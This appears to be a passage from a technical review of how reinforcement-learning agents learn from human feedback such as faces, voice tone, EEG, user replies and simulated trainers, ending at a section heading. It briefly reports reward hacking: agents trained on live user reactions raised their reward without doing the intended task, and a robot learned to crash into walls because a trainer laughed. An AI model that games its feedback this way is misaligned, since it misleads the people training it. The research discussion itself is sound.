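Irrelevant reactions add marks that the trainer didn't mean to give. A keyboard sends nothing when she does nothing, but a camera records her face all the time. Suppose she reacts to 10 moves in every 100, and the program confuses good with bad in 15% of those reactions. On the other 90 moves, it reports a reaction 10% of the time because she is talking or thinking about something else, and these 9 false marks are equally likely to be good or bad. The agent then receives 19 marks, of which 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 are wrong. The error rate has risen from 15% to 32%, and the agent needs about six times as many marks to tell a right move from a wrong one. Because the marks arrive nearly twice as often, training takes only about three times as long.

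Errors in turning a reaction into a value can be worse, because they may follow a pattern. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If a trainer laughs whenever a robot bumps into a wall, and the program counts happiness as +1, the robot learns to bump into walls, and more feedback reinforces the behaviour.

Matching a reaction to an action raises the same timing problems as matching a button press. In Cui and colleagues' recordings, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so TAMER and COACH, which assign feedback only to past actions, would match some reactions to the wrong actions.

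### The car robot that watched a face

Arakawa and colleagues built a working system of this kind with a GoPiGo3, a small robot car that had to navigate a physical maze. A camera filmed the trainer's face. MicroExpNet, a small, fast neural network trained to imitate a larger one, sorted her expression into one of eight categories, which the program then converted into a mark.

| Expression | Mark |
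|---|---|
| Happy | +1 |
| Anger, contempt, disgust, fear, sadness | −1 |
| Neutral, surprise | No value given |

The car presumably ignored neutral and surprised faces. Arakawa and colleagues don't describe any step for deciding whether an expression was about the car. They report that the classifier gave about 15% of the marks the wrong sign but the car still learned the maze well, and they conclude that DQN-TAMER is robust to such errors.

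The evidence is a video demonstration without a controlled comparison. Arakawa and colleagues did not compare the car with one that received no feedback, one that learned from buttons, or one that used a different algorithm. They also don't report the number of trainers or runs, or the learning times. DQN-TAMER learns from both the environment reward and the trainer, so the car might have solved the maze eventually without reading any faces. The study's controlled experiments can't make up for the missing comparison, because the simulated trainer's feedback was late, was often missing and eventually stopped, but the program never flipped its sign at random.

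The claim is still plausible, because random errors at this rate slow learning but leave the H-function's ranking of the actions intact. Errors from a face classifier may be less random, though. If the network classifies a trainer's resting face as sad, the car receives criticism whenever she is just concentrating. Also, only one of the six categories that carry a value counts as praise, so a network that guessed among them at random would criticise five times out of six. Separate error rates for happy and unhappy faces would have shown whether the car had this problem.

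### Faces in place of buttons

In 2007, Joost Broekens compared simulated robots learning a navigation task with and without facial feedback. To give the feedback, a person watched the robot, and a program added a fixed value for each of their expressions to the environment reward. The robot with this feedback learned significantly faster. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the person wore nine stickers on their face to help the program recognise the expressions. The experiment shows that facial feedback can help when a program reads it fairly reliably, but it doesn't show how well a program can read an unmarked face.

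Li and colleagues measured this in a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam. They recruited 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, and kept the data of 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, usually alongside family or friends who were training their own agents. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses, though every agent learned only from the key presses. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard of the group's scores.

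The researchers used the key presses to label the faces. They took the video from one second before each press to one second after it and trained a neural network to predict whether the press was positive or negative, which guessing gets right about half the time. The data contained about 207,000 presses, and the researchers tested the network only on people it had not seen in training. They left out the videos of 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum.

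| Condition | Signs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that facial expressions count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

People's faces moved more when they thought their expressions counted or when they could see their rivals' scores, and the network classified these livelier faces more accurately. Accuracy was lowest for people who were only pressing keys, whose expressions were probably the most natural. Arakawa and colleagues reported a 15% error rate, compared with 22% to 34% in the museum, but their trainer was deliberately using her face as the feedback signal and could smile or scowl clearly.

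To test whether an agent could learn from these predictions, Li and colleagues replayed each recorded session with the predictions in place of the key presses. In the first three conditions, the agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random marks. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct signs. By the calculation above, an agent needs four times as many marks at 66% accuracy as at 78%.

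The replay was easier than live training because the program used the key presses to decide when to look at the face, so it didn't have to find the relevant reactions among all the others. But the recorded trainers were responding to a different agent and couldn't correct what the new one had learned, which made the replay harder. The study also didn't test the main reason for using faces, which is that they might still carry useful feedback once trainers stop pressing keys. Key presses fell sharply as training went on, as in earlier studies, but the researchers analysed faces only around key presses.

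Many visitors later tried to teach Mario extra skills that earned no points, such as collecting mushrooms, and the agents' scores fell. Agents that learned from the original feedback, which the program had weighted to allow for timing, recovered, but agents that learned only from its sign (+1 or −1) did not, even though the signs were correct. Li and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a graded value from the face instead of just a sign.

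### Reactions from people who aren't teaching

Cui and colleagues studied people who had no instruction to teach or react, whereas everyone in the museum knew they were training an agent. The researchers told the 17 participants, mostly computer science students, only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The participants watched a simulated taxi drive around an 8 by 8 grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars.

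Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each participant's face beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random guesses. Their mean score was 0.21, equivalent to putting about 60% of the pairs in the right order. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.57. If people find these reactions hard to read, a program's rankings based on them probably won't be near-perfect either.

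Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from facial and head movements which of the three events had just happened. On new episodes with the same participants, its rankings were significantly better than chance. Faces distinguished good events from bad ones more clearly than the $1 loss from the $5 loss.

Smiles were common but did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, typically beginning about 1.5 seconds later. Cui and colleagues point out that the finding about smiles contradicts the assumption, built into the car robot and several other systems, that a smile is positive feedback. But the finding may not apply to the car's trainer, because someone who knows that "happy" means +1 can smile on purpose, whereas someone watching a taxi lose their money may smile because the crash is funny.

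The researchers also tested live learning with ten new people. The pandemic had closed their laboratory to visitors, so they recruited friends and ran the sessions at home without payment. The taxi used each person's reactions to work out which object was worth which amount. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of values that led to the best driving. The three amounts could be assigned to the three objects in only six ways, and the taxi already had a good driving strategy for each, so a few unreliable reactions could be enough to choose between them.

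A TAMER agent needs much more detailed information, because it has to learn the value of each action in each state. Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict from faces whether each action was the best available, its Q-value and its advantage. None of these networks did better on new data than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect that a face looks almost the same from one step to the next, even when one was right and the next wrong. Unprompted reactions therefore seem better suited to judging noticeable events than single moves.

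Facial reactions can also be used to evaluate whole attempts. Fourteen participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish, and a network trained only on the taxi recordings scored their reactions. When the researchers averaged the scores across participants, the resulting ranking of eight attempts agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). Averaging removes much of the noise in any one person's reactions, but a household robot with a single owner can't average across people.

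### Tone of voice

A spoken "yes" or "no" avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting smiles, because the word itself shows whether the feedback is positive or negative. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* examines whether the word's prosody (its loudness, pitch and rhythm) adds information about how good or bad the action was.

The researchers put 28 people into pairs. In each pair, a teacher guided an agent that had to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting a bomb. The teacher could say only "yes" and "no", and had instructions to speak as if to a two-year-old. The second person secretly controlled the agent but saw only an empty grid, so had to work out the task from the teacher's voice. With a person controlling the agent, the researchers didn't need to design a learning algorithm before recording how people speak to an agent that responds to their tone.

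Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" with significantly different loudness and energy from "yes", and "no" was generally louder. But loudness was a poor guide to how good the move was. It correlated significantly with the move's advantage for only three teachers, and no correlation was stronger than 0.25. One teacher showed the opposite pattern to the others, and across all 14 there was no significant relationship. Even the weak correlations may overstate the role of tone. The researchers counted the loudness of a "no" as negative, so some correlation would appear even if teachers said "yes" after good moves and "no" after bad ones at the same volume.

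The effect on learning was more encouraging, but the data came from only the four sessions with complete recordings. The researchers trained TAMER on these sessions afterwards, with and without tone. For three of the four teachers, tone significantly increased the number of states in which the agent had learned a best action, but the average improvement across all four was not significant. Since teachers differ even in the direction of the effect, the researchers suggest calibrating the agent to each person.

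### Brain signals

Electrodes can detect the brain's response to noticing an error even if the person's face and voice don't show it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that because the brain produces this response automatically, the agent can collect feedback without interrupting the task. The response also follows the error within about half a second, so it is easier to match to an action than a smile that may come three seconds later.

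Most earlier systems treated the response as a yes-or-no error signal and used it to relabel past behaviour or correct the agent's next move. They worked in simple tasks, but many had to be calibrated for each user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback* and an earlier paper, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), argue that a yes-or-no signal wastes information, because a classifier is more certain about some responses than others.

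A small calculation shows what the agent loses. Suppose the classifier estimates a 55% probability that the person noticed an error after one move and 95% after another. With a cut-off at 50%, both moves get −1. If an error counts as −1 and no error as +1, a probability p of an error gives an average mark of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

The doubtful move then gets −0.1 and the clear mistake gets −0.9, so uncertain readings barely affect what the agent learns. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. An overconfident classifier would bring back most of the original problem. A face classifier that reports probabilities could produce graded marks in the same way.

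However, there is no equivalent signal for praise. If the electrodes detect no error signal, the move may have been good, the person may have looked away, or the program may have missed the response. Counting every such case as +1 would reward the agent for acting while nobody was watching.

### The user's next message

An agent built on a language model gets reactions in words. When it helps a customer change a flight, the customer's next message may confirm a proposal, challenge it or ask what the agent meant. Often the only environment reward comes at the end, when a program checks whether the booking is correct. Training on that reward alone gives the same credit to every step of a successful conversation, including mistakes the agent later repaired.

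Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, propose Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which uses each reply as a mark for everything the agent did since the user's previous message. They call this stretch a segment, and it may include several messages and uses of software tools. The marks are as follows:

- **+1** if the user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied, or supplies information the agent asked for
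- **0** if the reply is vague or malformed
- **−1** if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind

The agent attempts each task several times, and FACA compares the attempts with one another. It calculates an advantage for each segment:

A = (R − average R) / spread of R + 0.5 × (f − average f) / spread of f

R is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and f is the mark for the segment. The averages and standard deviations come from the group of attempts. For f, segments are compared by position, so the second segment of one attempt is compared with the second segments of the others. Training makes the agent's words and tool calls in a segment more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Later reactions have no effect on earlier segments.

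Suppose the agent makes four attempts, two of which succeed, and that one attempt of each kind gets +1 for its first segment while the other gets −1. The first segments then have these advantages:

| Outcome | Reaction | A |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1 | 1.5 |
| Success | −1 | 0.5 |
| Failure | +1 | −0.5 |
| Failure | −1 | −1.5 |

The outcome still matters most, but when a conversation fails, the agent learns to avoid the poor start more strongly than the good one. If all four attempts fail, the outcome part is zero for each, and the agent can learn which start was better only from the reactions. In the training logs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 39% of the groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

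Comparing attempts also makes the effect of praise diminish, much as in COACH. If every attempt gets +1 at the same point, each reaction equals the average and adds no credit. During one training run, positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%, while the share of segments that received any credit from reactions fell from 86% to 83%.

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, three times each. They compared FACA with otherwise identical training that used only the final outcome. With FACA, the average success rate over nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. On one set of telecom tasks, the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84%, although neither method had trained on telecom, while on one set of retail tasks it fell from 69% to 62%. In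 the telecom tasks, users follow steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies show whether the agent's last instruction worked, whereas an airline customer often can't see whether the agent has changed the booking correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the marks on purpose, in single training runs of the smaller model.

| Marks used in training | Average success | Telecom success |
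|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Outcome and correct reactions | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Reactions shifted by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random signs | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed signs | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Shifting the reactions by one segment removed the whole benefit, and reversing their signs more than halved the success rate even though the final reward was still correct. These results are much better evidence than the car video that an agent can learn from natural reactions.

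But another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the users. It attached a private label to each message, such as "confirm" or "challenge", which FACA read and the agent never saw. With real users, a program would have to infer the label from the text, and it would make mistakes. It would also have to decide whether the user was reacting to the agent. FACA gives −1 when a user changes their mind, though the agent may not have caused it.

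Learning from real users also risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, that learned from people's reactions in a live product. Its designers found that optimising too hard for those reactions led to reward hacking. FACA gives reactions half the weight of the outcome partly for this reason, but an agent that learns only from reactions, such as smiles, has no such check.

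## Building a simulated trainer and checking it against people

A simulated trainer is a program that generates feedback with chosen imperfections. It can, for example, give the wrong feedback exactly 15% of the time and repeat the same mistakes while a different algorithm learns, which no person could do on request. All the controlled experiments behind DQN-TAMER used a simulated trainer. The program takes only a few lines to write, but it is harder to make it resemble a person in the ways that affect the result.

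### From a judgement to a late mark

The designer has six things to settle:

1. Choose a standard of judgement. This can be a rule, such as whether a move brought the agent closer to the goal, a policy that already does the task well, or a value function from a trained agent.
2. Turn each judgement into a mark of +1 or −1.
3. Drop some marks, keeping each one with probability p_feedback.
4. Flip the sign of the remaining marks with probability e.
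5. Draw a lag for each mark from the delay distribution and hold the mark in a queue until it is due.
6. Deliver nothing after t_stop.

In pseudocode:

```
at each time step t:
    the agent takes action a in state s
    if t > t_stop: skip the rest
    with probability p_feedback:
        mark = +1 if a meets the standard in s, otherwise −1
        with probability e: mark = −mark
        lag = a draw from the delay distribution
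        put (mark, due at t + lag) in the queue
    give the agent every mark that is due at t
```

If the program drops and flips feedback purely at random, the order of the two steps makes no difference, but it matters when the trainer's silence depends on her opinion. A trainer who ignores moves she dislikes acts on what she believes, so the program should apply her misjudgements first and then decide whether she responds. It should add errors such as a mistaken button press or a misread facial expression after that decision.

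Suppose p_feedback is 0.8, e is 0.1, t_stop is 9, and lags of 0, 1 and 2 steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A move earns +1 if it reduces the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. Ten moves might go like this:

| Step | Distance to goal | Correct mark | Mark sent | Lag | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 4 | +1 | +1 | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | 4 → 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 (for step 1), −1 (for step 2) |
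| 3 | 5 → 4 | +1 | none | – | nothing |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | +1 | −1 (flipped) | 1 | nothing |
| 5 | 3 → 3 (hits a wall) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 (for step 4) |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 (for step 6) |
| 7 | 4 → 3 | +1 | none | – | −1 (for step 5) |
| 8 | 3 → 2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | nothing |
| 9 | 2 → 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 (for step 8) |
| 10 | 1 → 0 | +1 | none (trainer gone) | – | nothing |

The agent made seven good moves and three bad ones, but it received two positive marks and four negative ones. The criticism for step 6 arrived before the criticism for step 5, and the praise for step 9 was still queued when the trainer left. An agent that treated every mark as immediate would match four of the six marks to moves that deserved a mark of that sign, but two of those four matches would be luck.

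### The DQN-TAMER simulator

Arakawa and colleagues judged moves by Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between two squares. In their maze, a move that reduces the distance to the goal gets +1 and any other move gets −1. In their second task, Taxi, the agent drives around a 5 by 5 grid to pick up a passenger and drop them at a destination, with both locations chosen at random from four marked squares. The reward is −1 for each step, +20 for a correct drop-off and −10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. Moves are judged by distance to the passenger before the pick-up and to the destination afterwards, so the same move from the same square can get opposite marks at the two stages.

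The lags had the probabilities in the example above, which give an average of 0.8 steps. The agents assumed that all three lags were equally likely. This assumption was wrong about the probabilities but correctly limited the lag to two steps, so the test was a mild one. Deep TAMER's bowling trainers, by comparison, were 40 to 80 steps late.

In the maze, Arakawa and colleagues compared high and low feedback probabilities, with and without delay. In another version, the agent saw only the eight squares around it instead of its coordinates. The simulated trainer still used the agent's true position, so the same action could receive opposite feedback in two places that looked identical to the agent, and the H-function could only learn the average. The simulator did not randomly flip the sign of the feedback.

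To test the effect of stopping feedback, they ended it after 30 episodes. Thirty direct runs to the goal take 150 moves, while thirty failed attempts take 30,000, so an agent that learns slowly can get far more feedback before the trainer leaves. A human trainer who leaves after 15 minutes would not give a slow learner this extra feedback.

### When the correct detour earns criticism

Manhattan distance ignores walls. In the map below, the agent is at A, the goal is at G, each # is a wall, and the bottom row is the edge of the maze.

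```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  A  #  G  .
.  .  #  .  .
```

The shortest route goes north twice, east twice and south twice. The first two moves increase the Manhattan distance from 2 to 3 and then to 4, so both earn −1. Every other move from A also earns −1, including walking into the wall. If the agent takes the correct first step, only the move back to A earns +1 from its new square. The same is true from the squares south and west of A.

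A TAMER agent that learned these marks perfectly would keep returning to A. If it made a random move one time in ten, it would continue north from the square above A on only about one visit in 40.

The other two standards work better in this position. The values in the table use a discount factor of 0.95, leave out the small penalty for each move, and assume that the agent takes the shortest route afterwards.

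| Move from A | Distance rule | Expert policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −1 | +1 | 0.77 |
| East, into the wall | −1 | −1 | 0.74 |
| South | −1 | −1 | 0.70 |
| West | −1 | −1 | 0.70 |

When two routes are equally good, an expert policy uses one, and a simulated trainer based on that policy criticises the other. This made a simulated Pac-Man trainer do worse than people. A value function gives both routes the same score, but the designer has to choose a cut-off between good and bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the cut-off by giving Deep TAMER the values themselves, taken from an agent fully trained on the true reward. Both the expert policy and the value function require someone to have solved the task already. For a small maze, a simpler fix is to measure the distance along open squares.

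Taxi has a similar problem. Picking up and dropping off don't move the taxi, so under the rule as written, even a correct pick-up earns −1. Every other action in the passenger's square also earns −1, because the distance there is already zero. Arakawa and colleagues don't mention an exception. Without one, an agent that learned only from the marks would have no reason to pick anyone up.

All the agents that used feedback had the same flawed trainer, but the flaw harms Deep TAMER most because it learns only from feedback. DQN-TAMER can still learn the way round the wall from the environment reward. Some of the difference between their results may therefore come from the trainer's distance rule. Repeating the experiment with distances measured along open squares would show how much.

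### Simulated teachers that compare recordings

Researchers who train agents on comparisons of recorded behaviour have a more varied set of simulated trainers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, defined six of them, which they call teachers. Each teacher receives two segments of behaviour and scores them using the task's true reward, which the agent doesn't see. For a segment of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, the score is

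R = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

With γ = 1 this is simply the total reward. The teacher prefers the first segment with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows the probability of picking the better one approaches 1.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
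| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always prefers the segment with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Chooses with probability P |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives recent steps more weight |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards the pair if both scores are below δ_skip |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Declares a tie if the scores differ by less than δ_equal |

The stochastic teacher's randomness depends on the size of the rewards. It picks the better segment 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2 and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. The myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment.

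The tie threshold can also change during training. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy comparisons, gives the formula as

δ_equal = (H / T) × average return of the current policy × 0.1

where T is the length of an episode. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 1 when the agent averages 200 points and 4.5 when it averages 900. This teacher stops noticing small differences as the agent improves.

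Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, with ten runs each, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms usually learned well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, and often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. An error rate of 10% is about what Loftin and colleagues estimated for their dog-training volunteers. That rate probably does more damage here because the agent has a limited number of comparisons and can't average out the errors. On the four-legged robot task, the skip and equal teachers worked better than the oracle, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly identical segments teaches the agent a difference that hardly matters.

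Some of these imperfections also apply to a trainer who judges single actions. The mistake teacher carries over directly, with ε as the error rate e. The stochastic teacher gives a more realistic model if the action's advantage replaces R₁ − R₂ in the formula. P then becomes the chance of praise, and most errors fall on close calls. With β at 10, an action that is 0.04 better than the agent's usual behaviour is praised 60% of the time, and one that is 0.5 better is praised 99% of the time.

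Skipping a comparison becomes silence after poor behaviour, which TAMER ignores even though it carries information. A tie has no exact equivalent because a single move isn't compared with another, but a trainer might stay silent after moves that make little difference. The myopic teacher is relevant only if the trainer judges a stretch of behaviour, in which case the teacher's weights resemble COACH's fading trace.

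B-Pref doesn't model delayed feedback or feedback that stops, because people can compare recordings at their own pace. Its tasks also give frequent rewards. Lee and colleagues leave sparse rewards to later work, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how well feedback makes up for them.

### Newer variants

Later simulators change what the trainer reports. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, simulated a person who rates whole runs. The program divides the range of possible returns into numbered bins and rates each run by the bin its return falls into. To add noise, it moves a chosen share of the ratings up or down by one bin. It can also use several narrow bins for poor behaviour early in training, when most runs are poor, and later merge them into one. Kharyal and colleagues based this change of scale on the observation that people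 adjust their standards over time.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, used a simulated person who labels the kind of behaviour in a clip, such as running, or marks it as irrelevant. They chose simulation to make the experiments easier to run and reproduce. *PRIMT* gets its synthetic feedback from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. A foundation model can provide feedback without a reward formula, but the designer has to measure its error rate instead of setting it.

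### What the simulators leave out

Under the distance rule, a move gets the same feedback in the first episode and the thousandth. People's feedback depends partly on how the agent has been behaving, and a program can imitate this by calculating the action's advantage under the current policy. But people have to guess the policy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study confirming that beliefs about what an agent can do significantly affect which behaviour people prefer, and that simple interventions can influence those beliefs. A faithful simulator would therefore need to model the trainer's beliefs about the agent, which may be wrong.

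The distance rule is also much harsher than human trainers. From any square, at most two of the four moves bring the agent closer to the goal, so an agent that moves at random earns at least as much criticism as praise. Real trainers mostly praise, so with a harsh simulator, researchers can miss the loops that agents get stuck in while collecting praise. Separate error rates for good and bad moves would make the simulated trainer praise more often.

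Most simulators keep their settings fixed until the trainer leaves, but a person's attention usually fades before then. A simulator can imitate this by gradually lowering p_feedback and lengthening the lags. Kharyal and colleagues' simulator, whose scale changes, is one of the few with built-in drift.

Treating errors as independent may be the most misleading simplification. Suppose e is 0.2 and the agent collects 25 marks for the same move in the same square. If the program decides separately each time whether to flip the mark, the chance that most of the 25 are wrong is below one in 2,000. But a person who misunderstands a position gets it wrong every time. To simulate that, the program can decide once for each move in each square whether the trainer misjudges it, and keep that decision. The overall error rate is still about 20%, but now a fifth of the moves are always marked wrongly. Walls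 similarly make the distance rule consistently wrong about some moves, though this was probably unintended.

Instead of choosing all these settings by hand, a designer can train a network to imitate a particular person, as GUIDE does.

### Why researchers simulate anyway

In the main maze comparison, Arakawa and colleagues tested three algorithms that used feedback, at two feedback probabilities, with and without delay. They ran each combination 30 times, three times from each of ten sets of starting conditions, for a total of 360 training sessions. People would have needed hundreds of hours for this and would have become better trainers along the way. The repetition is necessary because deep reinforcement learning results vary widely with the random numbers used. Arakawa and colleagues reported a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme runs.

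A simulator also lets the researcher change one imperfection at a time and know afterwards which feedback was wrong. When a person gives a surprising "bad", the researcher can't be certain whether it was a slip, a late response or a sincere opinion.

Poole and Lee object that studies use different and mostly simple tasks, compare their method with few rivals, and often publish only pseudocode, so it is unclear which approach works best. In one study they reviewed, every algorithm eventually reached optimal performance, which made it hard to tell which was the most robust. The same criticism applies to the small grids used for DQN-TAMER. These are objections to easy tests and missing comparisons more than to simulated trainers, which can help with the comparisons because every algorithm can learn from an identical trainer.

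Muslimani and Taylor argue that tests with real people are essential, partly because earlier work found that simulated and human feedback can lead to different results.

### Comparisons with human feedback

That earlier work, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. The robot learned either from a perfect simulated teacher like B-Pref's oracle or from a crowd of 2,033 people. In the crowd condition, 50 people compared each pair of clips and the majority decided. Each robot received 1,000 comparisons in ten rounds. The scores below are fractions of what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward.

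| Task | Before the last round: people | Before the last round: simulated | After it: people | After it: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Feedback from people and from the simulated teacher worked almost equally well for most of the feedback period, but the simulated teacher did better towards the end. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. The robot that people tried to teach to walk learned to run instead, since both feet left the ground at once.

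Random mistakes can't easily explain the gap, because a majority vote among 50 people removes most of them. The crowd must have shared some errors or missed some differences that affect the true reward. People also agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first, so higher agreement didn't mean better feedback. Robots trained on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement did worse at standing and walking than robots trained on 100 random pairs.

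After the first round of feedback on identical clips, the robots that learned from people did better than those that learned from the simulated teacher, scoring 0.66 versus 0.54 at standing, 0.87 versus 0.69 at walking and 1.01 versus 0.96 at running. In that round, people and the simulated teacher gave the same answer to only 58% to 75% of the pairs. People often declared a tie, which the simulated teacher never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, which fits with B-Pref's equal teacher doing better than the oracle on a hard task.

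Other studies test whether a method that outperforms others with simulated feedback also does so with people. Muslimani and Taylor's method first teaches the agent that random, low-quality behaviour deserves the lowest reward, so that people don't have to spend time criticising it. Sixteen people compared clips of the agent trying to swing up and balance a pole. Twelve worked on a version with a cart and seven on a simpler version, including three who did both. The method beat PEBBLE, one of the algorithms B-Pref tested, in both versions. On the cart version, it performed about as well with people as with the simulated teacher.

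Kharyal and colleagues did a similar check with ratings in 2026. Eight people watched clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and the researchers trained reward functions on 100 ratings per person and task. The raters chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 classes, and some used a class only once. They often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, which a program that sorts runs by return would not do. The new method, R4, still beat the earlier rating method, as it had in simulation. The hopping robot's average return was about 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier method. For the robot arm, simulated ratings gave slightly better results than human ones.

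The small gap is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or AI. The researchers told participants what good and bad behaviour looked like and let them replay or skip clips. The clips also came from agents trained beforehand, so participants could not adjust their standards in response to an agent learning from their ratings.

Together, these studies suggest that simulation is better at picking the stronger of two methods than at predicting how good the final agent will be. They don't test the parts of the DQN-TAMER simulator that deal with timing, because their participants all judged recordings.

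Checks against people are uncommon. Kharyal and colleagues cite Muslimani and Taylor's review of 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors. Of those that did, 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. The studies that reported a number of participants had between 4 and 143. The review excluded language models, and because it covered comparisons, it doesn't show how often researchers use outsiders to test methods that learn from single marks.

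### A checklist for judging a simulated result

- Does the standard ever criticise the right action? Look at detours, equally good routes and actions that don't move the agent.
- Does the paper give p_feedback, the error rate, the delay distribution and t_stop as numbers, and do the tests cover the values that people show in a similar task?
- How much does the algorithm know about the trainer? An agent that has the true error rate, or the correct maximum lag, has an advantage it would not have with a person.
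- Do the imperfections occur together? B-Pref changes one at a time, but a real trainer can be late, mistaken and half-attentive at once.
- Are the errors independent, or does the trainer repeat the same misjudgement?
- Do the marks change as the agent improves and the trainer tires, and is there more praise than criticism?
- Did every method get the same amount of the trainer's time? With equal budgets, a person who compares pairs watches twice as many clips as one who rates single runs, and a stop set in episodes favours slow learners.
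- Did the researchers tune the rival methods for this trainer, and include an agent with no feedback?
- How many runs are there, and how much do they vary?
- Has anyone outside the research team trained the agent live, on the same task and with the same controls?

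## Combining human feedback with sparse rewards: DQN-TAMER and its alternatives

An agent that receives both human feedback and an environment reward needs a rule for combining them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human feedback rich but flawed and the environment reward ("MDP reward" in their title) poor but flawless. A good rule uses the human feedback early, while the environment reward is still hard to reach, without letting the trainer's mistakes become part of the goal.

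### Reward, value or choice of action

Poole and Lee sort the options by which part of the learner the feedback changes. In the formulas below, H(s, a) is the predicted feedback and β is a weight the designer chooses.

- Reward shaping adds the feedback to the environment reward: r′ = r + βH(s, a). A simpler version adds the raw mark.
- Value shaping adds it to the Q-function, both when the agent chooses a move and when it updates its estimates: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a).
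- Policy shaping changes only the choice of action. In action biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) but leaves H out of its updates. In control sharing, it takes the action with the highest H with probability β and otherwise chooses as usual.

Suppose a trainer mistakenly praises a step into a dead end, so H is 1 for that step, and β is 0.5. With reward shaping, the agent earns an extra 0.5 whenever it takes the step, and Q-learning passes part of that value back to the squares before it. With action biasing, the agent visits the dead end too often, but its Q-function records only the maze's reward of −0.01 per move, so the mistake disappears from the agent's behaviour if β later falls to zero.

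Recent systems use different methods. GUIDE adds the trainer's continuous ratings directly to the sparse reward at the end of the task, according to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025). *CueLearner* trains a model on the trainer's suggestions and uses it to refine the agent's proposed actions, which steers exploration without changing the reward.

### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

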